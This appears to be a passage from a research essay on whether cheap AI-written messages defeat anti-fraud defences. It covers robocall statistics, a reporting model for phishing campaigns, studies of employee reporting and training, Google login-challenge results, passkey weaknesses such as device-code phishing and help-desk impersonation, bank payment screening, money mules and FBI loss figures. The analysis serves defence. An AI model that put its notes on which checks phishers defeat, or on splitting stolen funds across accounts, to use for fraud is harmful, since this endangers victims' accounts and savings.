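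SIM farms are one source of phone numbers. They hold many SIM cards in devices called SIM boxes, which place calls through the mobile network as if from ordinary phones. TNS names SIM-box fraud as one reason carriers can no longer trust A ratings. In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced that it had seized more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards around New York, about as many numbers as the example requires. The agency linked the equipment to threats against officials, so the seizure shows how many numbers someone can assemble but not how many scam calls they made. Altwlkany and colleagues mention an Interpol operation in South Africa that seized just over 1,000 cards. Unlike a list of spoofed numbers, a farm of either size occupies a physical place where police can find it.

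### Whether heavy calling brings its own remedy

If calling in high volume reliably led to suppression, robocalls should have become rarer as these defences accumulated. The table combines YouMail's estimates, reported in Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* and by ConsumerAffairs, with FTC complaint counts that Altwlkany and colleagues collected.

| Period | US robocalls | Do Not Call complaints | Share of complaints about robocalls |
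|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50–55 billion | 2.12 million | 54.6% |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion | 2.09 million | 52.7% |
| 2025 | 52.5 billion | 2.6 million | 61.2% |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | 48.7 billion | – | – |

The total for 2025 was flat, but telemarketing and scam calls rose by 15.6%, according to figures from the consumer group US PIRG that Altwlkany and colleagues cite, and complaints about robocalls rose by more than 40%. Calls to the older honeypot, however, fell by between 25% and 50% from 2019 to 2024. The two measures can diverge because honeypots don't get the reminders that YouMail counts, and robocall operators may learn to avoid honeypot numbers. Prasad and colleagues could not attribute the fall to any one cause.

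YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the 2026 robocall total about 13% below the same period of 2025. The monthly count reached a low in October 2025, two months after the FCC removed the 1,200 providers. The removal may have contributed to the drop, but by July 2026 the count had risen more than 15% from that low.

Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835, compared with $1,000 for fraud by text message. The total works out to about 3.6 cents for each of the year's roughly 31 billion telemarketing and scam robocalls. This figure is rough, because live callers took some of the money and many victims never report a loss, but it suggests that mass calling is profitable only because most calls cost almost nothing.

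On balance, the experience of phone networks weakens the claim that high volume gets a campaign stopped by exposing it. High volume did make calling campaigns visible, often a year before anyone acted, but the people who could see them couldn't stop them, and some of the carriers that could were earning money from the calls. Large email providers differ because they both see a campaign and control the inbox.

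The US also seems to be an extreme case. Each American number in the Infobip honeypot received about 700 calls, while numbers elsewhere averaged four. Some countries block calls using rules that require neither a trace nor a recording. Since November 2025, Italian carriers have rejected about 7.5 million calls a day that arrive from abroad but display an Italian number. This rule stops even the first call of a campaign, although a scammer with a supply of Italian SIM cards could get around it.

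## How quickly reports from recipients stop a campaign

An employee who recognises a phishing email can report it to a security team that controls everyone's inbox, while most people who recognise a robocall campaign have no such team to alert. The damage from a phishing campaign then depends on how many people fall for it before somebody reports it and the team reacts.

### A simple model of reporting

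This purely illustrative model assumes that an attacker sends messages one at a time. Each recipient falls for the message with probability p, reports it with probability r, or ignores it, and the first report stops the campaign immediately.

Let E be the number of successes the attacker can expect. With probability p, the next message brings him one success and he carries on. With probability 1 − p − r, it brings him nothing and he carries on. Otherwise the campaign is over. So

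E = p(1 + E) + (1 − p − r)E

which simplifies to E = p/r.

If each message has a 10% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of being reported (r), and the first report stops the campaign, the attacker can expect about two successes whether he planned to send a thousand messages or a million. For N planned messages, the exact figure is (p/r) · (1 − (1 − r)^N), which in this example reaches 99% of its limit at 90 messages. If the security team waits for three reports before acting, he can expect six successes. An attacker who needs only one success is better off, with a p/(p + r) chance, or 67%, of getting it before the first report.

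In practice, blocking takes time. If the attacker sends at a steady rate, then

successes ≈ sending rate × reaction time × p

where the reaction time runs from the campaign's first message until defenders block its remaining messages or links. At 1,000 delivered messages a minute, a reaction time of five minutes and p = 10%, he gets 500 successes. Only the first 5,000 messages count, and another 995,000 waiting to go out would add nothing. Doubling the sending rate would double his successes, while doubling the planned total would leave them unchanged.

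The total number of messages matters again if an attacker can send them all before defenders react. Sending a million messages in five minutes would mean sending 200,000 a minute, the kind of surge that volume limits catch.

The figure of 500 also depends on people still being able to act on messages delivered before the block. In the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign, only about 10% of the people who clicked did so immediately. If the same were true here, and nobody else clicked within five minutes, defenders could limit the attacker to about 50 successes by also disabling the link.

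### How quickly employees report

The best data on reporting come from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, at random times, and gave them a button for reporting suspicious mail.

Employees clicked on 5.67% of the 117,864 emails and reported 9.4%. For 4.14% of the emails, they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. This makes p/r 0.6 for clicks and 0.44 for dangerous actions. If the first report stopped a campaign at once, the campaign would have a 38% chance of getting at least one click.

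The click rate was low partly because the company put a warning on two thirds of the emails. Employees clicked on about 10% of the emails without a warning and 3.5% of those with one. A real phishing email that the filter doesn't flag carries no warning, so 10% is the better estimate of its click rate. At that rate, p/r would be about 1.1 if warnings didn't affect how often people reported the emails.

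*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated emails sent to faculty and staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% and reported 5.62%, so p/r was about 2.2. That is nearly four times the company's ratio, but it would still be a tiny return on a campaign of a million messages.

At the company, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign targeted 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would arrive within five minutes "with high probability". Based on their figures, that probability is between 55% and 92%.

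A larger campaign should draw its first report sooner. If 10,000 employees received an email at once and reported it at the company's rate, about 94 reports would arrive in the first five minutes. But the time needed to check a report and block the campaign doesn't shrink in the same way, and the number of people deceived during that delay grows with the number of emails sent at once. Lain and colleagues could only infer how fast employees would report a mass campaign, because the company had spread its emails over many months.

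Reports need checking because many are false alarms. About 68% were accurate, or 79% if reports of spam count as accurate. An automated system examined each reported email more thoroughly than the company's filter had, for instance by following its links, and left staff only about 1.5 emails a day to handle. In the last five months of the study, reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns with 28,830 emails, an average of 114 each.

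Automated checking of reports may work less well on tailored messages. The filter in Braunschweig flagged only one of 3,949 such messages, and an automated checker could also dismiss a reported conference invitation as harmless. If it does, the report does not stop the campaign, and r is effectively zero until a person looks at the email.

Reporting also depends on relatively few people. Only 29% of the company's participants ever reported an email. At the university, people who had reported one simulated email reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A campaign aimed at a department with no habitual reporters could last much longer than expected from the average reporting rate.

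Reporting at the company did not decline over the 15 months, and employees who were told that an email they had reported was malicious went on to report more than those who weren't.

### How long attacks on the public last

Reports from the public can take much longer to have any effect. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied phishing pages that imitated a major financial services company between October 2018 and September 2019. Many of these pages loaded images or scripts from the company's real website, and others sent people there afterwards, so the company could observe the visits. It recorded 4.8 million visits from people who had used its website before. The number of people must have been smaller, because the average victim loaded 2.43 pages, although the abstract refers to 4.8 million victims.

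The table shows the average course of an attack, measured from the first victim's visit.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page | 1 hour before |
| First victim's visit | 0 |
| Detection by anti-phishing organisations | 9 hours after |
| Browser warnings reach their full effect | 16 hours after |
| Last victim's visit | 21 hours after |

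By the time an attack was detected, 63% of the victims had already visited the site. Browser warnings then took several hours to reach most people. Compared with before detection, an attack was still 72% as effective after one hour and 44% after two. From the seventh hour on, it stayed below 10%.

In the earlier example, if defenders took nine hours to react instead of five minutes, the attacker would get 54,000 successes instead of 500, but he would have to send 540,000 messages. Sending more messages does help him against defenders this slow, and his gains level off only after half a million messages.

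The first user report reached the company an average of 9.6 hours after the first email. Oest and colleagues conclude that companies should treat such reports only as a secondary way to discover attacks. Convenience probably explains much of the difference from the employees' reports. An employee pressed a button that alerted the employer directly, while a customer had to forward the email to the company it impersonated. Large email providers also collect reports from their users and may get them sooner, but the 9.6-hour average doesn't include those reports.

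A few attacks were far more successful than average, and the largest 10% accounted for 89% of the recorded visits. One lasted 259 days, and another drew almost 50,000 visits in a single day. When the researchers reported pages from the most sophisticated attacks, the attackers often moved to a new address on the same server before the block took effect, so defenders had to start again.

The conclusion that total volume doesn't matter is weaker if attackers can launch new campaigns that defenders don't recognise from earlier ones. An attacker limited to 500 successes per campaign could then get 5,000 from ten campaigns.

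Late detection can still prevent some theft. At least 7.42% of the recognised visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.2 days after visiting the phishing page. The company could therefore secure many victims' accounts before anyone stole from them.

### Why one source counts hours and another counts weeks

More recent figures are much higher. The internet infrastructure company Akamai reports that the average phishing attack lasted 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 22 days in the second quarter of 2026. Even the lower figure is about 25 times the 21 hours that Oest and colleagues found.

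The two companies were probably measuring different things, though Akamai's summary doesn't define lifespan. The 21 hours run from the first victim's visit to the last. A page can stay online for weeks after that while browsers warn almost everyone away, and a measure based on when a page or domain disappears would include those weeks.

The average duration also depends heavily on what counts as one attack. When Oest and colleagues grouped all the pages on the same domain, the average in their data rose from 21 hours to 13.55 days. Their 21-hour average also gives little weight to very long attacks, because they generally counted only visits within a week before or after a page's address appeared on a list of known phishing sites.

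The fall from 48 to 22 days is hard to interpret. Akamai attributes it to attackers replacing their infrastructure faster, which would leave defenders less time to respond. But faster blocking could also cause it, since attackers have no reason to keep a blocked domain. Neither figure gives the reaction time in the model, which depends on when people stop reaching the page.

### Whether people learn from repeated phishing

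The largest recent test gives little support to the idea that people learn to recognise phishing by seeing more of it, so that the deception rate falls as attackers send more. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. After the first month, 9.7% had clicked at least once, and after the eighth, 56% had.

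This rise doesn't mean people became worse at spotting phishing. The average click rate was 12.7% per email, and employees received about 7.5 emails each. If everyone had the same chance of clicking each time, roughly 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual share was lower because some people clicked repeatedly. The same was true at the company studied by Lain and colleagues, where 32% of employees clicked on at least one of eight emails, compared with the 37% expected if everyone had been equally likely to click.

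The rising total means that someone who ignored seven campaigns may still fall for the eighth, as hundreds of employees in San Diego did.

The San Diego experiment also tested training by randomly assigning employees to see either an error page or one of four kinds of training page when they clicked. Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more, since click rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy.

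Many earlier studies found larger benefits from training, but Ho and colleagues point out that most of them tested volunteers in laboratories. In one study, the volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. In San Diego, over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Some field studies also found that clicks fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison, so clicks could have fallen because the later emails were less tempting. A study by Siadati and colleagues offers stronger evidence of a benefit. It covered 19,000 employees and 26 different emails, though it relied on a statistical model instead of random assignment.

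The design of the training may explain some of the disagreement. Employees in San Diego who had completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who had received it but not completed it. Those who completed a static training page showed no similar advantage, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because more careful people finish training.

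Training can also backfire. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees assigned to voluntary training clicked 16% more often and did something dangerous 27% more often than those assigned to none. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. The researchers didn't test mandatory training.

Hydari and colleagues tried to account for lasting differences between people, and estimate that clicking on an email and seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar tactics. It largely disappeared when the training page explicitly urged people to report phishing or explained how such emails exploit emotions and mental shortcuts.

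In the p/r model, raising r can reduce expected successes as much as lowering p. After adjusting for differences such as the choice of email, Ho and colleagues estimate that training made employees 9.5% less likely to click. At the company studied by Lain and colleagues, raising the reporting rate from 9.4% to 10.3% would reduce expected successes by about the same proportion. Giving employees an easy reporting button and confirming their correct reports may therefore be a better use of resources than another page of advice.

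### Whether convincing messages draw fewer reports

The model's weak point is that p and r may not be independent. A message that fools more people probably also raises less suspicion among those it doesn't fool, so it could both increase p and reduce r.

In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants said they would click on the most personal emails about a third more often than on emails that mentioned only a workplace. The share they said they would report fell from about 25% to 16%, so p/r roughly doubled, from 1.3 to 2.7. Real employees report far less than these participants said they would, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

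There seem to be no field data on how often people report individually tailored messages. The Braunschweig experiment couldn't provide any, because the university had told its employees to delete suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues deliberately used broad emails that could go to anyone in the company. Even among those, reports ranged from 832 to 2,538 per email, or 5.6% to 17% of recipients, so the content affects reporting.

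The table assumes the Braunschweig click rate of 10.4% and that the first report stops the whole campaign. Only the first reporting rate in the table was measured, and it is for generic emails.

| Reporting rate | Messages sent before reporting stops the campaign, on average | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 6% | 17 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 104 |

Victims' own reports may keep the rate from falling to zero. Among employees who did something dangerous and saw no training page, 6% immediately reported the email. If victims of tailored messages reported at the same rate, there would be one report for about every 17 victims, even if nobody else noticed the attack. But fewer victims might have second thoughts after a more convincing message.

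A low reporting rate helps the attacker most when he also splits his campaign into groups that defenders can't link. Suppose he sends a million tailored messages in 20,000 groups of 50, and each report stops only its own group. Without any reports, he would get 104,000 clicks. With a reporting rate of 9.4% and immediate blocking, he would get about 22,000, almost 80% fewer. With a rate of 1%, he would get about 82,000, because most groups would run out of messages before anyone reported one.

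## Login checks and payment controls after a deception succeeds

An attacker who has tricked someone out of a password still has to log in with it. If he wants money, he also has to move it where the bank can't recover it. The payoff rate depends on both steps, and many of the clicks that count as successes in a phishing experiment would not get an attacker through both.

Attackers don't try to use many of the passwords they steal. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, followed 400,000 Google accounts whose passwords phishers had stolen between February and May 2018. Only 20.4% of the accounts had any new sign-ins during those months. The phishers may have been waiting to use the other passwords, or they may have wanted them for another service.

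### How well login checks stop different attackers

When someone enters the right password from an unfamiliar device or country, Google can ask for further proof of identity. It chooses the strongest check that the account's owner should be able to pass, and doesn't offer an easier one to anyone who fails.

Doerfler and colleagues at Google and New York University measured how often these checks stopped three kinds of attacker. Bots tried leaked or guessed passwords on huge numbers of accounts. Phishers used passwords they had collected in bulk. Targeted attackers went after particular people, often by spear phishing. The data covered 300,000 checks shown to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers. A dash in the table means there were too few cases to give a rate.

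| Check | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key (a small physical device) | 100% | 100% | – |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code from the phone's settings | 100% | 100% | – |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – |
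| Answer to a security question | – | 93% | – |
| Date the account was created | – | 91% | 100% |
| Naming the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Naming the registered phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | – |
| Code sent to any email address | – | 61% | – |
| Code sent to any phone | 100% | 45% | – |

The phone-based checks worked less well against attackers who put more effort into each victim. Text-message codes stopped every bot in the sample, 96% of phishers and 76% of targeted attackers, the last with a margin of error of six percentage points. Phone prompts stopped 90% of targeted attackers, with a margin of nine points. The other rates for targeted attackers come from too few cases to be reliable.

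Bots failed because they could not get the code, though some may only have been testing whether passwords worked. A phisher can get the code from the victim, who types it into the fake page expecting to be logged in. Phone prompts probably do better than text messages because they show the login's location and device type, while a text message contains only the code.

Login questions about the account owner gave little protection against phishing, since phishers can ask for a phone number on a fake page as easily as for a password. Security questions did much better, partly because the answers phishers gave were wrong 78% of the time. The victims probably couldn't remember their own answers.

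Together, Google's checks blocked more than 99.99% of bots' attempts and 92% of attacks that began with phishing. If phishers got into 8% of the accounts that had new sign-ins, they got into only about 1.6% of all the accounts whose passwords they held. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because phishers stole some of the passwords late in the study and may have used them after it ended.

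These results matter for AI because targeted attackers succeed more often partly by spending more time on each victim. If AI gave mass phishers the same persistence, their success rate might rise sixfold against text-message codes, from 4% to 24%, and tenfold against phone prompts, from 1% to 10%. By comparison, tailoring the email less than doubled the click rate in Braunschweig. This is an extreme case, since the targeted attackers may also have had better tools, and their victims were different people. The data are also eight years old. Software that relays codes automatically has spread since then, so text-message codes probably stop fewer ordinary phishers today.

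If Google demanded the strongest check at every login, it would lock out too many account owners. In an experiment on people using familiar devices or networks, 35% passed the phone prompt and 45% entered the text-message code. They could skip the check after five seconds, which lowered these rates, but 38% of people didn't have their phone available when challenged (Google, 2019). Most people who fail a check try again, and over 97% got into their accounts within a short time.

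### What passkeys stop and what they leave open

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays in the owner's phone, computer or password manager, and the website holds only the matching public key. When the owner logs in, the device signs a random challenge from the website. The browser allows this only on the domain where the passkey was created, so a fake domain can't get the signature, and the owner has no password to type there. Security keys use the same domain check. Authenticator apps don't, because they have no access to the address of the website the person is visiting.

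This defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising a deception. If the chance of phishing a usable password is zero, sending more messages won't yield any. Evidence from real attacks is thin, however, so confidence in the method comes mainly from its design. Judging by the margin of error, the 100% figure for phishers is based on only about ten attempts, and the data contain just two targeted attempts on accounts with security keys, both unsuccessful.

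An attacker can still get into the account in other ways. After a login, a website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the person logged in. Malicious software on the owner's computer can copy the token, and whoever has it can often use the account without logging in. A phishing page that relays a password and code to the real site can also capture the token, but a passkey prevents this because the login never completes on the fake domain.

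Device-code approval is harder to defend against. Some services let people log in on a television or similar device by entering a short code on their phone or computer. An attacker can start such a login on his own device and trick the victim into entering the code. The victim does this on the genuine website, where a passkey works normally, so the passkey doesn't stop them from approving the attacker's device. Organisations can turn off this kind of login for employees who don't need it.

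Every service also needs a way to let people back in after they lose their phone, so an account with a passkey is only as secure as the weakest method that can replace the passkey. In 2018, if an account had no two-factor authentication, Google sometimes accepted weaker proof during recovery than at login, such as access to any email address. The email check alone stopped only 61% of phishers, so Google required several checks in succession and blocked recovery from suspicious devices and networks.

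At many companies, the help desk can reset an employee's login, so an attacker can call and pretend to be that employee. AI makes a convincing voice easy to produce, but all the calls go to the same help desk. Fifty calls from impostors in a week would be easier to notice there than fifty phishing emails spread over fifty inboxes. Mobile carriers have a similar weakness. An attacker who persuades a carrier to move a victim's number to his own SIM card receives the victim's text messages.

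The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counted 971 of these SIM swaps in 2025, down from 1,075 in 2023. Losses that year were $17.4 million. Criminals who took over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff caused far larger losses, totalling $359.7 million across about 4,700 complaints, or roughly $76,500 each. A passkey would stop these criminals from obtaining a password, but a customer who believed them could still log in and transfer the money.

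### How banks recognise a fraudulent payment

Banks therefore also use software to score the risk of each payment by comparing it with the customer's history, including usual amounts, devices and past recipients. This works best against a thief with a stolen password, who behaves differently from the owner. If the owner is tricked into making the payment, the device and location look normal, and perhaps only the amount and recipient are unusual.

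The receiving account can provide more evidence of fraud, because one account often takes money from several victims. In March 2025, a property buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to an account named in a fraudulent email. The FBI asked the banks to freeze the account, which turned out to hold money from other victims. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank knew about the earlier freeze and contacted the sending bank, which recalled the money.

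This is an aggregate countermeasure, since one report in Missouri protected a victim in Oregon whom the FBI did not know about. It did not depend on how the emails were worded.

According to the FBI, attackers who take over an account sometimes split the money into 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at different banks. Each receiving bank may see only one ordinary payment, but the sending bank can still notice that a customer has suddenly paid 50 new recipients.

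Many banks also compare the payee name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. A mismatch exposes an invoice that names a real supplier but gives a criminal's account number. The check is less useful when the scammer gives the victim the account holder's real name and a story to explain it. Delaying a payment gives the victim time to reconsider or talk to someone before the money leaves.

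Once the money has left, speed matters most. The FBI tries to freeze stolen money through a procedure it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, in which it contacts the receiving bank and any banks the money moved on to. In 2025 it did this for 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. In one case, two home buyers' full payment of $449,000 was still in the receiving account, although their lawyers had tried and failed to reach the bank.

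That recovery rate doesn't apply to fraud in general. The average incident involved almost $300,000, and the 3,900 incidents were only 0.4% of the complaints the FBI received that year. The frozen money was about 3% of all reported losses.

### Why more fraud makes alarms more reliable

A bank that stops a payment risks annoying an honest customer, and honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones. Let d be the share of payments that are fraudulent, s the share of frauds that raise an alarm, and f the share of honest payments that raise one by mistake. Then

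share of alarms that are real = d · s / (d · s + (1 − d) · f)

Suppose the bank detects 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments. For every million payments, the results are as follows.

| Fraudulent payments | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |
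| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 990 | 89% |

The bank bothers more than 12 honest customers for each fraud it catches at the lowest fraud rate, but only one for about every eight frauds it catches at the highest.

Herley describes the same problem for attackers, who have to find a few profitable victims among millions of people. He compares it with screening mammograms, which have a detection rate of about 94% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. If a fraud detector had the same rates and 1 payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, about 1 alarm in 700 would be real. The detector in the table is far better, because its detection rate is 800 times its false-alarm rate, compared with 14.5 times for mammograms.

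More reliable alarms don't by themselves reduce the attacker's success rate. In every row of the table, 20% of the fraudulent payments get through, so a hundred times as many attempts produce a hundred times as many successes. The bank also has to handle over eight times as many alarms.

A rise in fraud lowers the attacker's success rate only if the bank responds with stricter checks. Suppose a stricter setting detects 95% of frauds but wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. When 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and customers would be unlikely to tolerate so many false ones. When 1 in 100 is fraudulent, 49% of the alarms are real, and the bank misses 500 frauds per million payments instead of the 2,000 it would miss under the looser setting. A wave of fraud therefore makes it reasonable to use a setting that would be too strict when fraud is rare.

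Even a large AI campaign is unlikely to make 1% of all payments fraudulent, but it could easily reach that share within a smaller group, such as large first payments to accounts opened in the past month. Banks can apply strict controls to that group and leave other payments alone, which gives attackers a reason to use older accounts with an ordinary history. Those accounts usually belong to someone else, whom the attacker has to recruit, deceive or hack.

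### Why stolen passwords are hard to turn into money

Obtaining enough accounts may limit an attacker more than obtaining passwords. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from Regulation E, which limits American consumers' liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50. Most banks promise to refund the full amount.

Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password, or at least tell afterwards who made them. Otherwise, a dishonest customer could easily send her savings to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect a refund, and banks would soon go bankrupt. Banks make irreversible payments harder to deny, for instance by requiring customers to sign and show identification in person.

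The thief therefore needs a money mule to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. In the paper's example, he sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as a commission and forwards $8,100 through a service such as Western Union. When the victim discovers the theft, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, which leaves the thief $8,100 richer and the mule $8,100 poorer. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

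Banks freeze a mule's account once victims complain, so each mule is soon useless. Florêncio and Herley cite a journalist who interviewed more than 150 mules and reported that most handle only one transfer. Passwords were far easier to get than mules. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year, and using them all would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated in 2010 that criminals might have as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each one that their mules could handle.

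The prices of bank logins also suggested that emptying an account was hard, since criminals offered the logins for 5% or less of the money in the accounts. The offers are weak evidence, as Florêncio and Herley acknowledge, because nobody had observed an actual sale. Their 2010 paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, had already identified recruiting mules as the bottleneck in online fraud.

A thief seems better off making a few large transfers than many small ones, even though each large transfer is more likely to be noticed. Florêncio and Herley calculate that to have an even chance of taking $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10, the thief would need each transfer to have less than a 0.07% chance of being noticed.

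The limit can be written as

accounts emptied ≤ mules × transfers per mule

Suppose an attacker's million tailored emails all arrive and draw 104,000 clicks, and one click in ten gives him a bank login, for a total of 10,400. If he has 100 money mules who each handle two transfers, he can empty only 200 accounts. Another million emails would double his logins but not the number of accounts he could empty. The extra logins would help him only by giving him more accounts from which to pick the 200 richest.

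### Whether cryptocurrency and willing victims have loosened the limit

The argument covers theft from American consumers' bank accounts with stolen passwords, but most of the money Americans now report losing online is lost in other ways. When a scammer persuades someone to send money, the victim authorises the payment and so does the mule's job. Refund rules for unauthorised transfers generally don't help, and if the victim sends cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the payment.

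The table gives the five kinds of online fraud with the highest losses in the FBI's 2025 complaints.

| Type of fraud | Reported losses | Average per complaint | Share of losses involving cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | 84% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 3% |
| Technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | 57% |
| Romance and similar frauds | $0.93 billion | $40,100 | 42% |
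| Government impersonation | $0.80 billion | $24,600 | 35% |

Together these made up 75% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI received more complaints about phishing or spoofing than about any other crime, 191,561 in all, but they accounted for only 1% of the losses, or about $1,100 each. The 1% figure understates phishing's contribution, because a phishing email that leads to a false invoice probably counts as business email compromise. Even so, the most expensive frauds depend on persuading someone to pay, and a shortage of mules for stolen passwords does little to limit them.

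Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 54% of all reported losses. The average loss in those complaints was $62,604, more than five times the average in the rest. Cryptocurrency may not have caused the larger losses, since scammers who have spent weeks on a wealthy victim may prefer it. Its share of losses has not grown since 2024, when it was about 56%, so any loosening of payment controls it brought had mostly happened by then.

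Victims usually have to buy the cryptocurrency first, often with money from a bank account, which gives the bank a chance to intervene. Some scammers avoid the bank by sending people to cash machines that sell cryptocurrency. In 2025, complaints involving these machines numbered 13,460 and reported losses of $389 million, 58% more than was lost a year earlier. People aged 60 or over lost two thirds of that money.

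Long frauds also leave time to intervene. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. It reached 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom didn't know they were being deceived. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or almost $60,000 per person, though it can only guess how much they would otherwise have sent.

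Business email compromise losses involve almost no cryptocurrency, so banks can still recall many of the payments. Florêncio and Herley cite five thefts from organisations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken. The FBI's 2025 figure of 58% is lower, but neither set of cases is representative, so the comparison can't show whether recalls have become less effective. Florêncio and Herley underestimated what businesses could lose. They calculated that if thieves took $10,000 from 1% of small American businesses every year, the total would be $125 million. Reported losses from business email compromise are now 24 times that, although the victims include larger organisations and many of the losses don't involve a stolen password.

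It isn't clear whether mules are still as scarce as they were in 2011. A criminal who spreads one victim's money over 50 accounts doesn't seem short of mules. But the criminals in the Oregon case sent $6 million to an account that banks had frozen a month earlier, which suggests they either hadn't noticed or had no better account to use. The account's owner was also a victim. A scammer had convinced him that he had received too much money and should send $1 million of it to Hong Kong.

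Recruiting a mule is itself social engineering, and AI could make it easier because a model can write convincing job offers and answer every applicant. But each mule still needs an account that the bank hasn't closed, and banks generally check identity documents before opening one. The number of mules should therefore grow more slowly than the number of messages, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

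Other ways of collecting money take even more work per victim. In about 725 complaints in 2025, scammers sent couriers to collect gold or cash. The losses came to $312 million, or $430,000 per complaint, and exceeded the total from all 191,561 phishing complaints. No attacker could send couriers to a million people, but AI might help a gang find and persuade its victims, using volume to search for a small number of very large payments.

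### Whether losses have risen with cheap AI text

Fraud losses in the FBI's totals grew more slowly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 than they had before. They should have grown faster if cheap AI text had overwhelmed the defences.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
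| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by an average of 57% a year between 2020 and 2022 and 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, but the yearly increase in dollars rose from about $3 billion to about $3.5 billion. Nobody knows what would have happened without AI. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom may have made the earlier growth unusually high, and AI may have sustained growth that would otherwise have faded.

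Most of the increase in total losses since 2020 comes from larger losses per complaint. The number of complaints rose by only 27% in five years, from 791,790 to 1,008,597, while the average loss almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700. Sending far more messages would probably produce many more victims, so this pattern fits the spread of high-value frauds better than a surge in low-effort attempts.

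The last two years look different within individual types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2023 | Complaints in 2025 | Change in complaints | Change in loss per complaint | Change in total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | +84% | +3% | +89% |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | +128% | −11% | +102% |
| Romance and similar frauds | 17,823 | 23,159 | +30% | +10% | +42% |
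| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 24,768 | +15% | −10% | +3% |

Here the growth came mainly from more cases, which is what easier attempts would produce. But business email compromise grew least, even though it should be among the frauds that benefit most from well-written, tailored emails. Its losses fell in 2024 and then rose by 10% in 2025. Criminals may have been slow to use AI for it, as suggested by the low share of AI-written text that Barracuda found in such emails. Or payment checks and recalls may limit this fraud more than the effort of writing the emails did.

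The fall in phishing and spoofing complaints, from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, is weak evidence that filters are working better. Over the same period, such complaints from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Older people can hardly have become 17 times as likely to encounter phishing while everyone else saw much less of it. A change in how people filed complaints or how the FBI recorded them is a more likely explanation, and it could have affected the total too.

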